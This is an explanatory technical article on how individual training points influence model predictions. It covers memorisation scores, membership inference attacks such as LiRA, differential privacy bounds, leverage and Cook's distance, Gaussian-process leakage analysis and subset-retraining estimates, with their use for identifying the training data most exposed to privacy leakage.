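# How individual training points influence a model's predictions, and how this reveals which data are most exposed to privacy leakage

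## What influence, memorisation and exposure mean

The influence of a training example is how much a machine-learning model's predictions would change if the model were retrained without that example. The change is tiny for most examples but large for a few. Those few raise a privacy problem, because if one person's record visibly shifts the model's output, someone who can query the model may be able to tell that the record was in the training data.

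An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a cat that is labelled "chair". A classifier trained on this photograph can learn to label it "chair". A classifier trained on the same data without the photograph would not, because nothing else in the data suggests that this cat is a chair. If predictions are scored against the dataset's labels, removing this one example changes the prediction for the photograph from right to wrong.

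### Leaving one point out

A training set is a list of training points, here images with their labels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. This loss is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches 0.

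Chance enters too. The parameters start from random values and the examples arrive in small batches in random order, so two runs on identical data end in slightly different models. A fair comparison therefore averages over runs. Write $S$ for the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ for the same set without point $i$, $A(S)$ for the random model that training on $S$ produces, and $\ell(f,z)$ for the loss of model $f$ on example $z$. The leave-one-out influence of point $i$ on the loss at a test point $z$ is

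$$\Delta_i(z) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[\ell(f,z)] - \mathbb{E}_{f \sim A(S)}[\ell(f,z)].$$

A positive value means that point $i$ helps with $z$, because the loss rises without it. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of work on memorisation, uses the same difference with any performance measure in place of the loss. The sign flips if a higher value of that measure is better.

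Suppose that models give "chair" a probability of 0.9 on the cat photograph when they train on it and 0.02 when they do not. The losses are then 0.11 and 3.91, so the influence is 3.8.

That calculation measured self-influence, the effect of a training point on the model's prediction for that same point. Cross-influence is the effect of a training point on the prediction for a different example. The mislabelled cat photograph might push the model towards predicting "chair" for a second, correctly labelled photograph of the same cat. Its cross-influence on the second photograph would then be negative.

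### Memorisation as self-influence

"Memorisation" had no agreed formal meaning until Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for labels as a difference of two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(S)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the share of training runs in which the model outputs the recorded label $y_i$ for the image $x_i$ when the point is in the training data. The second is the same share when the point is left out. If the model outputs "chair" in 98 of 100 runs with the photograph and in none without it, the memorisation score is 0.98. An ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat scores about 0, since models recognise the cat either way. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised once the score passes a fixed constant such as 0.5.

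The memorisation score is self-influence measured by the chance of a correct label instead of the loss. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) give one formula for the influence of point $i$ on accuracy at any example, which becomes the memorisation score when that example is point $i$ itself. The images they found with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled, while those with scores near 0 included plainly typical ones.

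However, a low score can mean either that the model gets the point right without training on it or that it gets the point wrong even after training on it. A blurred picture that no training run fits has a high loss but a memorisation score of zero, so difficulty is a poor stand-in for memorisation. Usynin and colleagues give the same warning about the size of a point's gradient (the direction and strength of the parameter change that the point contributes in training), which people often use as a substitute because it takes little compute.

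The word "memorisation" also suggests more than its definition covers. A score of 1 concerns only the label, and does not imply that anyone could reconstruct the photograph from the model's parameters.

### Why memorisation is not overfitting

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the error rate on new examples minus the error rate on the training set. Usynin and colleagues document that many earlier papers used this gap to measure memorisation.

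The two quantities do have an exact relation. Feldman showed that the memorisation score, averaged over all the points in a training set and over random draws of that set, equals the expected generalisation gap. The argument is short. Averaged over points, the first probability in the score is accuracy on the training set. A point that has been left out is just a fresh example from the same source, so the second probability averages to accuracy on new data. (Strictly, it is the accuracy of a model with one training point fewer, which in practice makes almost no difference.)

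But the average memorisation score doesn't show how memorisation is spread across the training points. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and measured a gap of 8 percentage points between training and test accuracy. By Feldman's identity, the average memorisation score is then about 0.08. Every image might score 0.08, or 2,000 images might score 1 and the other 23,000 score 0. The generalisation gap is the same in both cases, but those 2,000 images are much more strongly memorised in the second.

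Memorisation should also be distinguished from overfitting because overfitting is a fault, while memorising a rare example can improve predictions on similar rare examples. This benefit is the core of Feldman's "long-tail" explanation of why accurate models memorise. Usynin and colleagues also cite evidence that memorisation usually begins before overfitting, so stopping training when test performance starts to fall does not reliably prevent memorisation.

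### Guessing who was in the data

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. For example, if a model was trained on data from participants in a study of a disease, finding that a person's data was included suggests that they have the disease.

Carlini and colleagues define the attack as a game. A referee draws a training set, trains a model on it and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee picks a point from the training set; if tails, the referee draws a fresh point from the same source. The attacker receives the point and its label, may query the model and draw more data from the source, and then must guess how the coin landed.

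Two rates describe how well the attacker does. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Overall accuracy combines the two, which can hide a privacy threat. Carlini and colleagues compare two attackers who are both right 50.05% of the time on average. One identifies a known 0.1% of users without error and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Only the first threatens anyone's privacy, so researchers now report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

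The simplest attack labels a point a member whenever its loss is low. On the CIFAR-10 network above, it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident. This is because easy images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

So the attacker needs to know what loss to expect on this particular point if it was in the training set (the "in" world) and if it was not (the "out" world). To find out, the attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, some with the point and some without it, then checks which group's outputs on the point are closer to the target model's. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) turns this comparison into a formal test.

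### Why one model cannot show exposure

An exposed point is a training point whose membership an attacker infers correctly much more often than chance across repeated trainings. A real attacker usually faces a single model, but the definition uses repeated trainings because a correct guess about one model may be luck, and the next training run may reverse it.

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured this by training 200,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with each image having a 50% chance of inclusion. They attacked every model and recorded how often the attack correctly judged whether each image was in the training set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so doubling the rate and subtracting 1 gives the attacker's advantage, which runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for an attack that is always right. With this many models, the measure is extremely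 stable. Scores from two separate batches of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998, and the two lists of the 5,000 most exposed images had 4,974 in common.

Results are much less reliable with only a handful of runs. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, compared the sets of "vulnerable" points that the attack flags at extremely low false-positive rates, and found that the sets varied greatly from run to run. They cite earlier work with a similar result, in which LiRA's lists from different runs shared fewer than 40% of the points that appeared on either list at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Rankings by strength of evidence were more stable than these lists, although the very top of a single run's ranking was still unstable. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025)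 reports similar instability in language models, where the verdict on a given text can easily flip with the random seed that sets the order of the training batches.

Pooling many points from one model does not solve the problem. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that publishes whether one named person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Measured over a dataset of $|D|$ people, the attacker's true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most $1/|D|$, so the defence looks better as the dataset grows, even though the named person has no privacy. They found a milder version of this effect in five existing defences on CIFAR-10. Using attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at images that mimic the most vulnerable ones, they measured roughly ten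 times as much leakage as a standard evaluation over the whole dataset.

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) shows that false-positive rates pooled over a whole dataset are not calibrated for individual points. A threshold that yields 0.1% false positives overall can yield a much higher or lower rate for an individual point. Drawing all the shadow datasets from one fixed pool, as most studies do, also inflates the estimates.

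### Differential privacy as a bound on the worst case

Influence and exposure are measurements, and they differ from point to point. Differential privacy is a promise about the training method: adding or removing any one training point changes the probability of any outcome by at most a set amount. In symbols, for every two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one point, and every set $R$ of possible outcomes,

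$$\Pr[A(S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in R] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ makes the guarantee strong, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Aerni and colleagues stress that the only randomness is in the training method and the attacker. The bound holds for every dataset and every point, including outliers.

Differential privacy directly limits how well an attack can succeed. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker whose false-positive rate on a point is 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most about 0.27%.

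It also limits memorisation. Let $p$ be the probability that the model outputs the point's label with the point in the data, and $q$ the probability without it. With $\delta = 0$ the promise requires $p \le e^{\varepsilon}q$. Applied to the opposite outcome, a wrong label, it requires $1-q \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)$. The gap $p-q$ is widest when both hold with equality, which gives $q = 1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, and so

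$$p-q = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} = \tanh(\varepsilon/2).$$

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that this is the exact cap for any score between 0 and 1, when memorisation is defined by replacing the point with a random one instead of deleting it. Feldman's earlier cap, $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$, is looser. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 1.72, which does not restrict a score that cannot exceed 1, while the exact cap is 0.46.

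At $\varepsilon = 8$, a value common in practice, even the exact cap is 0.999, so a method can satisfy the guarantee and still memorise some label almost completely. The guarantee does not show whether this happens or for which points.

### Does influence find the exposed points?

Self-influence is the difference in a model's prediction on a point when it is trained with that point and when it is trained without it. An attacker with shadow models exploits a difference between the same two cases, so ranking training points by influence might put the exposed ones at the top.

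The link between memorisation and exposure can be proved for one very simple attacker, who sees only the predicted label and says "member" whenever it matches the recorded one. For a given point, this attacker's true-positive rate is the first probability in Feldman's score and the false-positive rate is the second. The memorisation score is the difference between them, which equals the attacker's advantage when the point is in the data half the time. A point with a score near 1 is therefore exposed even to this attacker, provided that the score and the attack refer to the same random choice of the remaining data.

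A point can be exposed even if its memorisation score is low. Suppose training on a point raises the probability of its correct label from 0.9 to 0.999. The model predicts the right label either way, so the memorisation score is zero, but an attacker who sees the probabilities may easily spot the shift if they vary little between training runs. If they vary a lot, the same shift is hard to distinguish from that variation. The average difference between models trained with and without the point does not measure how much the probabilities vary.

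Points with equal scores can also face different risks. A point scores 0.5 if the model labels it correctly in every run that includes it and in half the runs that leave it out. Another point also scores 0.5 if the model labels it correctly in half the runs that include it and in none that leave it out. A correct label makes an attacker nearly certain that the second point was in the training data, but not the first.

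Carlini and colleagues noticed that the images easiest to attack in their 2022 experiments matched the outliers that Feldman and Zhang had found by measuring memorisation. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) shows similarly odd images among the most vulnerable in CIFAR-10, including a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. This resemblance is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that influence can rank points by exposure. Moreover, anyone who has already trained thousands of models to measure influence could have used them to run the attack. The practical goal, which Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé pursue in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), is to find the exposed points without training any shadow models. This requires that influence predicts exposure and that an estimate of influence from a single trained model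 is accurate enough to preserve the ranking.

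## What can be proved for linear regression and Gaussian processes

Measuring a point's self-influence normally means training the model again without it. For linear regression, a short formula gives the exact effect of leaving out any one point, using only a single fit to the full data. Statisticians used this formula in the 1970s to find observations that distorted their results. Researchers can now use the same algebra to determine exactly which points an attacker could identify, at least for simple models.

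### Residuals, leverage and Cook's distance

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of features, such as its floor area and age. Least squares picks the $p$ weights that minimise the total squared error over $n$ training points. The residual of point $i$ is its recorded value minus its predicted value, $e_i = y_i - \hat y_i$, and the squared residual is the point's loss.

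A point's leverage, $h_{ii}$, is how far its own prediction moves when its recorded value rises by one unit. If a house has leverage 0.9 and someone raises its recorded price by £10,000, the refitted model's prediction for that house rises by £9,000. Let $X$ be the table of features, with one row for each training point, and let $x_i$ be the features of point $i$. Then

$$h_{ii} = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i.$$

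The recorded values do not appear in this formula, so leverage measures only how unusual a point's features are. It lies between 0 and 1 and averages $p/n$ over the training set.

Now let $e_{-i}$ be the error on point $i$ of a model fitted to the other $n-1$ points. The leave-one-out identity is

$$e_i = (1-h_{ii})\,e_{-i}.$$

To see why, suppose we fit the model without the point, then add the point back with the model's prediction as its recorded value. The weights stay the same, because the added point has no error. If we then change the recorded value to the real one, it shifts by $e_{-i}$. By the definition of leverage, the prediction moves by $h_{ii}e_{-i}$ in the same direction, which leaves a residual of $(1-h_{ii})e_{-i}$.

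At a leverage of 0.01, a training residual of 1 means a leave-one-out error of 1.01. At a leverage of 0.9, the same residual means an error of 10. Squaring both sides of the identity gives the point's self-influence on the loss:

$$e_{-i}^2 - e_i^2 = h_{ii}(2-h_{ii})\,e_{-i}^2.$$

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted one number for the effect of deleting a point on all the weights together. Cook's distance is the squared change in the weights, scaled by the statistical uncertainty in them. It works out as

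$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_{ii}}{1-h_{ii}}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e_i}{s\sqrt{1-h_{ii}}},$$

where $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the noise in the recorded values. The studentised residual $t_i$ is the residual divided by its standard error, so it measures how badly the point fits. The other factor grows with leverage.

Cook gave an example of four points with studentised residuals of 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.2 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. All four have the same Cook's distance, so a point that fits well can influence the fit as much as an outlier if its leverage is high enough. In a second example, with employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the most influential year was 1951. It had neither the largest studentised residual nor the highest leverage, so looking only for the largest value of either would have missed it.

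Substituting the leave-one-out identity into Cook's formula gives $p s^2 D_i = h_{ii}e_{-i}^2$, so self-influence on the loss is $(2-h_{ii})\,p s^2 D_i$. When leverages are small, Cook's distance and self-influence rank points in practically the same order.

Cook also compared how much deleting a point changes predictions for different inputs. Relative to the uncertainty of each prediction, the change is largest at the deleted point's own features, so no cross-influence of a point exceeds its self-influence.

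### One fixed point and random companions

Cook's formulas apply when the analyst can see the whole dataset. An attacker usually cannot see the other training points, so they need the distributions of the target point's loss with and without that point in the training data. Dorseuil and colleagues derived both distributions for linear regression.

They hold one point $(x_i, y_i)$ fixed and draw the other $n-1$ at random. The features of the random points follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Their recorded values equal a weighted sum of the features, with true weights $\theta$, plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Two numbers then describe everything that matters about the fixed point:

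- The structural error, $\varepsilon_i = y_i - x_i^\top\theta$, is the error that the true weights would make on it. (It has nothing to do with the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy.)
- The population leverage, $\bar h_i = x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i$, is the squared distance of its features from the centre of the data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. It can exceed 1, and its average over random points is $p$.

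The first step is to find the ordinary leverage, which now depends on the random companions:

$$h_{ii} = \frac{\bar h_i}{V+\bar h_i}.$$

Here $V$ is a random number with a chi-squared distribution whose mean is $n-p$. When $n-p$ is large, $V$ stays close to that mean.

Next comes the error of a model that never saw the point:

$$e_{-i} = \varepsilon_i + \sigma\sqrt{\bar h_i/V}\;Z,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $V$. The first term is the error that would remain even with perfect weights. The second comes from errors in weights estimated from limited data, and it is larger for unusual points because small errors in the weights have more effect far from the centre.

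The loss on point $i$ when the model is trained without it is $e_{-i}^2$. By the leave-one-out identity, training on the point reduces this loss, multiplying it by $\left(V/(V+\bar h_i)\right)^2$. This factor depends on leverage alone, but the loss without the point depends mostly on the structural error.

Averaging the difference over the random companions gives the expected gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{-i}-\ell_i] \approx \frac{2\varepsilon_i^2\bar h_i}{n-p} + \frac{4\varepsilon_i^2\bar h_i+\bar h_i^2(2\sigma^2-3\varepsilon_i^2)}{(n-p)^2}.$$

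The first term is usually much larger than the second. In it, $\varepsilon_i^2$ measures how badly the model fits the point, $\bar h_i$ measures how unusual the point's features are, and $n-p$ is the number of training points beyond the minimum needed to determine the weights. The 2 comes from squaring the residual.

### The best attack on a single point

If $n-p$ is large enough to treat $V$ as the constant $n-p$, the loss with the point has the same distribution as $c^2$ times the loss without it, where $c = (n-p)/(n-p+\bar h_i)$. Dorseuil and colleagues derive an optimal attack, which classifies the point as a member if its loss falls below a threshold chosen for that point. LiRA has to estimate the two loss distributions from shadow models.

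(The threshold rule is exactly optimal only when $|\varepsilon_i|$ is no larger than the spread of $e_{-i}$. For a badly fitted point, a loss very close to zero is rare with or without the point, so it is weak evidence of membership. The difference is negligible in the example below.)

The attacker's difficulty is that the loss also varies with the choice of companions. Training on the point moves its residual by about $|\varepsilon_i|\bar h_i/(n-p)$, while different companions spread the residual by about $\sigma\sqrt{\bar h_i/(n-p)}$. The ratio of shift to spread is

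$$\frac{|\varepsilon_i|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\bar h_i}{n-p}}.$$

The square of this ratio is the first-order gap divided by $2\sigma^2$. In this model, the points with the largest expected gap are therefore, to first order, also the easiest to attack.

The table applies the formulas to four points in an example with a noise variance of 1, ten features and 1,010 training points, so $n-p = 1000$. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate at the best threshold.

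| Point | $\varepsilon_i$ | $\bar h_i$ | Expected loss gap | Attacker's advantage | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary features, badly fitted | 3 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| Unusual features, no structural error | 0 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Unusual features, badly fitted | 3 | 50 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.5% |

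For the last point, the first-order term is $2\times 9\times 50/1000 = 0.9$, and the second-order term subtracts 0.06. The equally unusual point with no structural error has a first-order term of zero. Its gap of 0.005 comes entirely from noise in the estimated weights, and the point is no more exposed than the typical one. Leverage multiplies the exposure of a point that fits badly, but here it does not expose a point on its own.

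An attacker who accepts only 0.1% false positives would detect even the last point in just one model out of 200, although its gap is more than 160 times that of the typical point. No single point influences the model much, because there are about a hundred training points for every weight.

The risk falls further as the dataset grows, because each point has less influence on the weights. With ten times as much data, the gap falls to about a tenth of its previous value and the ratio of shift to spread falls to about a third. This holds only if the number of features stays fixed. A typical point has $\bar h_i \approx p$, so if the number of features grows in proportion to the data, $\bar h_i/(n-p)$ does not shrink.

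### An attacker who knows everyone else's data

Least squares is deterministic, so an attacker who knows the other $n-1$ points can compute the weights with and without the target, compare them with the published weights and determine with certainty whether the target was in the training data. Differential privacy protects against this attacker by adding noise, but its guarantee has to cover the worst case.

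*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) defines the privacy loss of a given person in a given dataset. The definition keeps the inequality of differential privacy but applies it only to that dataset with and without that person. If the trainer adds normal noise to the weights, with more noise in the directions that the data determine poorly, the person's privacy loss is proportional to $|e_{-i}|\sqrt{h_{ii}}$.

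The square of this is $h_{ii}e_{-i}^2$, which is Cook's distance up to a constant. The first-order gap of Dorseuil and colleagues has the same form, with $\varepsilon_i^2$ and $\bar h_i/(n-p)$ in place of $e_{-i}^2$ and $h_{ii}$. So the ranking rule is squared error times leverage whether the attacker knows none of the other data or all of it.

In a simulation, Wang found that the privacy loss of the people in the dataset was less than a tenth of the worst-case guarantee. But each person's privacy loss depends on everyone's data, so publishing these figures would leak information. Wang suggests that the trainer keep them confidential, even from the people concerned.

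### Classification with many features

Most models in this field are classifiers, often with more parameters than training points. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023) extended the exact analysis to logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of one of two labels. Its analysis lets the number of features grow in proportion to the number of training points.

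Their main theorem plays the part of the leave-one-out identity. Let $v$ be the score (the weighted sum) that a model trained without the point would give it. In the limit of large $n$ and $p$, the score after training on the point has the same distribution as the value of $w$ that minimises

$$\gamma\,\ell(y_i, w) + \tfrac12 (w-v)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant fixed by the problem. The first term pulls the score towards the recorded label and the second resists the move. Putting squared error in place of the logistic loss gives $y_i - w = (y_i - v)/(1+2\gamma)$, which is the leave-one-out identity with $1-h_{ii} = 1/(1+2\gamma)$. Tan and colleagues compared the predicted distributions with 500 simulated training runs for each of four fixed points, and found a close match.

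In this setting, they proved that as the number of features per training point grows without limit, the advantage of an attacker who uses a single loss threshold for everybody approaches 1. A fixed penalty on large weights does not prevent this. However, exposure also depends on regularisation, not just on model size. When they strengthened the regularisation as the model grew, larger models could reach a lower test error at the same level of exposure. They found this both in calculations for logistic regression and in experiments with neural networks trained with early stopping.

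### Comparing whole distributions of predictions

A difference in average loss is only one way to compare models trained with and without a point. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, proposed a more general measure. Take two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one point (or a few), and an input $Q$ on which to query the models. Let $f_D(Q)$ and $f_{D'}(Q)$ be the distributions of the prediction at $Q$ over training runs. Leave-one-out distinguishability is the distance between the two:

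$$\mathrm{LOOD}(Q; D, D') = \mathrm{dist}\big(f_D(Q), f_{D'}(Q)\big).$$

Different choices of distance and output give the quantities defined earlier. If the distance is the difference in means and the output is the loss on a test example, the result is leave-one-out influence. If the distance stays the same, but $Q$ is the differing point and the output is whether the predicted label is correct, the result is Feldman's memorisation score. Measuring leakage requires a distance that covers the whole distribution, since an attacker can exploit any difference in shape. Ye and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio that an optimal attacker would compute, and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

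To calculate these distances without training anything, they model the predictions as a Gaussian process. This is a random function whose values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel $K(x,x')$ gives the covariance between its values at two inputs, so inputs with a high covariance tend to get similar predictions. "Training" means conditioning the random function on the recorded labels, which the model treats as the function's values plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The prediction at $Q$ is then normal with mean and variance

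$$\mu_D(Q) = K_{QD}(K_{DD}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y_D, \qquad \Sigma_D(Q) = K_{QQ}-K_{QD}(K_{DD}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{DQ}.$$

Here $y_D$ is the list of labels, and each $K$ is a table of kernel values between the inputs named in its subscripts. Gaussian processes are relevant to deep learning because a randomly initialised neural network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide, with a kernel that depends on the architecture.

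The result is simplest when the query is the differing point itself. Let $\mu$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the prediction without the point, $y$ its label, and $g = v/(v+\sigma^2)$. Adding the point changes the mean to $\mu + g(y-\mu)$ and the variance to $(1-g)v$. The average residual shrinks from $y-\mu$ to $(1-g)(y-\mu)$, so $g$ is the point's leverage. The KL divergence, taken from the model without the point to the model with it, becomes

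$$\frac12\left[\frac{v}{\sigma^2} - \ln\!\left(1+\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\right) + \frac{g\,(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

The last term is again leverage times squared leave-one-out error. The other two terms depend only on leverage and nearly cancel when it is small, which is why leverage without error hardly mattered in the regression example.

They do not cancel for a very isolated point. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$, $v = 9$ and the label $y$ equals $\mu$, the average prediction from the other data. Adding the point leaves the average prediction unchanged, so any measure based on means is zero. But the standard deviation of the prediction falls from 3 to 0.95, and an attacker can use this greater consistency to detect that the point was in the training set. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the prediction is within 1.5 of $\mu$ is right for 89% of the models trained with the point and wrong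 for 38% of those trained without it.

Ye and colleagues found this pattern in simulations that used ordinary images and images of random pixels as the differing point. Some points, especially the random-pixel images, were easy to attack despite a small difference in means. The KL divergence followed attack success much more closely.

### Where an attacker should query

An attacker who can send any input to the model seems to learn the most by querying the target point itself. Ye and colleagues proved that, for a common class of kernels, the KL divergence has zero slope when the query equals the target point. Zero slope is necessary for a maximum at an interior point but does not guarantee one, so they also searched numerically. In Gaussian processes built from networks, moving the query away from the target point in a random direction always reduced the leakage. Optimised sets of two, four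 or eight queries never revealed more than the single query at the target point.

These results hold because conditioning on one more label multiplies the probability of each possible function by the likelihood of that label, which depends only on the function's value at the labeled point. The prediction at that point therefore contains all the evidence about membership, and no set of other queries can add to it. This is closely related to Cook's result that deleting a point has its largest scaled effect at the point's own features.

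The argument requires that the point affect the model only through its own label. It fails if the trainer first rescales all the data using their mean and spread, because adding one point then slightly changes every input. In that case, Ye and colleagues found queries that leaked slightly more than the point itself.

They also started from random pixels and adjusted a query to maximise the divergence. The result usually looked like the training image that differed between the two datasets. This attack requires much more than access to one model, because calculating the divergence requires the prediction distributions with and without the unknown image.

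### Checking against trained networks

To test whether these results hold for real networks, Ye and colleagues trained 4,500 fully connected networks and measured the effect of 90 randomly chosen points by retraining. Points that were easy to attack in the Gaussian process were generally easy to attack in the networks. The Gaussian-process difference in means also matched the measured change in predictions better than two standard gradient-based estimates did. Retraining took 100 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), while the Gaussian-process calculation took 40 GPU minutes.

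The result about the best query held approximately for trained networks. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, attacks worked best with queries close to the target image, though not always identical to it.

The calculation can also be used to compare architectures that differ in their activation function, the simple non-linear function that a network applies at each unit. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives it a sharp corner, while GeLU is smooth. In very deep networks, the kernel approaches the same value for every pair of inputs, so the network barely distinguishes between inputs and no single point can affect it much. Earlier work had shown that the kernel's distance from this constant shrinks like $1/L^2$ with depth $L$ for ReLU, but only like $1/L$ for smooth functions. Ye and colleagues proved that leakage is small when the kernel is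 nearly constant, and concluded that smooth activation functions leak more.

The proof gives only an upper limit on leakage, and a higher limit for GeLU does not mean that GeLU must leak more. The evidence that it does leak more comes from experiments. Across 500 images, leakage in the Gaussian processes was higher with GeLU, by a factor of more than 1.1 in 95% of cases, and the difference grew with depth. In a test on 20 images, attacks on trained ten-layer networks also succeeded more often with GeLU.

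Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using the statistics of each training batch, is another design choice that affects influence. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) also compares prediction distributions with and without a point, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. Networks were trained on random subsets of data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The mislabelled points had consistently high influence with batch normalisation and more spread-out influence without it, a result that no exact theory predicted.

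### What the exact results leave out

In linear regression the features are fixed, so a training point can change only their weights. A Gaussian process has the same restriction because its kernel is fixed before training. A deep network learns its own features, so one unusual image can change how the network represents other images. Leverage formulas that assume fixed features don't capture this effect. Dorseuil and colleagues apply their formulas to a network's last layer, which is linear, and acknowledge that this ignores what the earlier layers learn.

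Ye and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that the Gaussian process describes a network at the start of training, when much of the feature learning happens. They expect its properties to carry over "at least partially", and acknowledge that trained networks and their Gaussian-process counterparts perform differently. Their results agree with retraining, which is good evidence that the approximation works for small, fully connected networks on simple image tasks, but weak evidence that it works for much larger models with other architectures.

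Least squares also has a single best set of weights, and the leave-one-out identity holds only if training reaches it both with and without the point. A deep network has many sets of weights where training could settle, and training often stops before reaching one. The influence of a point can then depend on the learning rate, the order of the batches and when training stops, none of which appears in the formulas. The distributions that Dorseuil and colleagues derived also assume normally distributed features, whereas real data often contain small clusters of similar examples.

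The theory therefore gives a strong reason to expect that points with both high leverage and large error are also exposed in deep networks. However, only retraining can measure how closely a ranking by these two quantities matches the true ranking for a given network.

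## Measuring influence by retraining many models

Researchers check faster estimates of influence in deep networks against the results of retraining, but retraining separately for each training point requires far too much computation.

### The cost of leaving out one point at a time

A typical training point changes a model's predictions less than a new random seed does. Suppose that a network labels a test image correctly in 60% of runs with a certain training point and in 50% of runs without it. If a researcher trains one model with the point and one without, the two will agree on whether the label is correct half the time. A fifth of the time, only the model trained without the point will be correct, wrongly suggesting that the point hurts accuracy on that image.

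Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, but slowly. Estimating one point's influence with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs, or about 100 runs for $\sigma = 0.1$. Feldman and Zhang used CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, so estimating the influence of every point this way would take about five million runs. Each of their main networks took about four hours to train on one GPU. At that rate, the runs would take one GPU more than 2,000 years.

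### Training on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang's solution was to leave out many points at once, at random, and reuse every model for every point:

1. Draw $T$ random subsets of the training set, each containing $m$ of the $n$ points.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each training point, sort the models into those that trained on it (the "in" models) and those that did not (the "out" models).
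4. Subtract the share of out models that label the point correctly from the share of in models that do. The difference is the point's estimated memorisation score.
5. To estimate the point's influence on a test example, compare the same two groups of models on that example instead.

They set $m$ to 70% of the data and trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, so about 2,800 models were trained with each image and 1,200 without it. A larger $m$ would bring the training sets closer to the full dataset, but would leave fewer models trained without each image.

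The target of the estimate is the leave-one-out influence of a point, averaged over random sets of $m-1$ companions. This works because adding point $i$ to $m-1$ random companions gives the same distribution as drawing $m$ random points and keeping only the draws that include $i$. (The out models have $m$ points instead of $m-1$, which makes practically no difference.)

Let $r$ be the smaller of the two shares, in or out. Feldman and Zhang proved that the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

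$$\frac{1}{rT} + \frac{1}{(1-r)T} + \frac{e^{-rT/16}}{2}.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $T = 4000$, the first two terms are $1/1200$ and $1/2800$, and the third is negligible. The sum is 0.00119, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.035. With the 2,000 models trained for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error is at most about 0.049.

The true error is smaller than the proven bound because the proof uses half of the models for each term and allows for an unlucky split, while the calculation uses all of them. A share estimated from $k$ models has a variance of at most $1/(4k)$, so the estimate's standard error is at most about 0.017 for 4,000 models.

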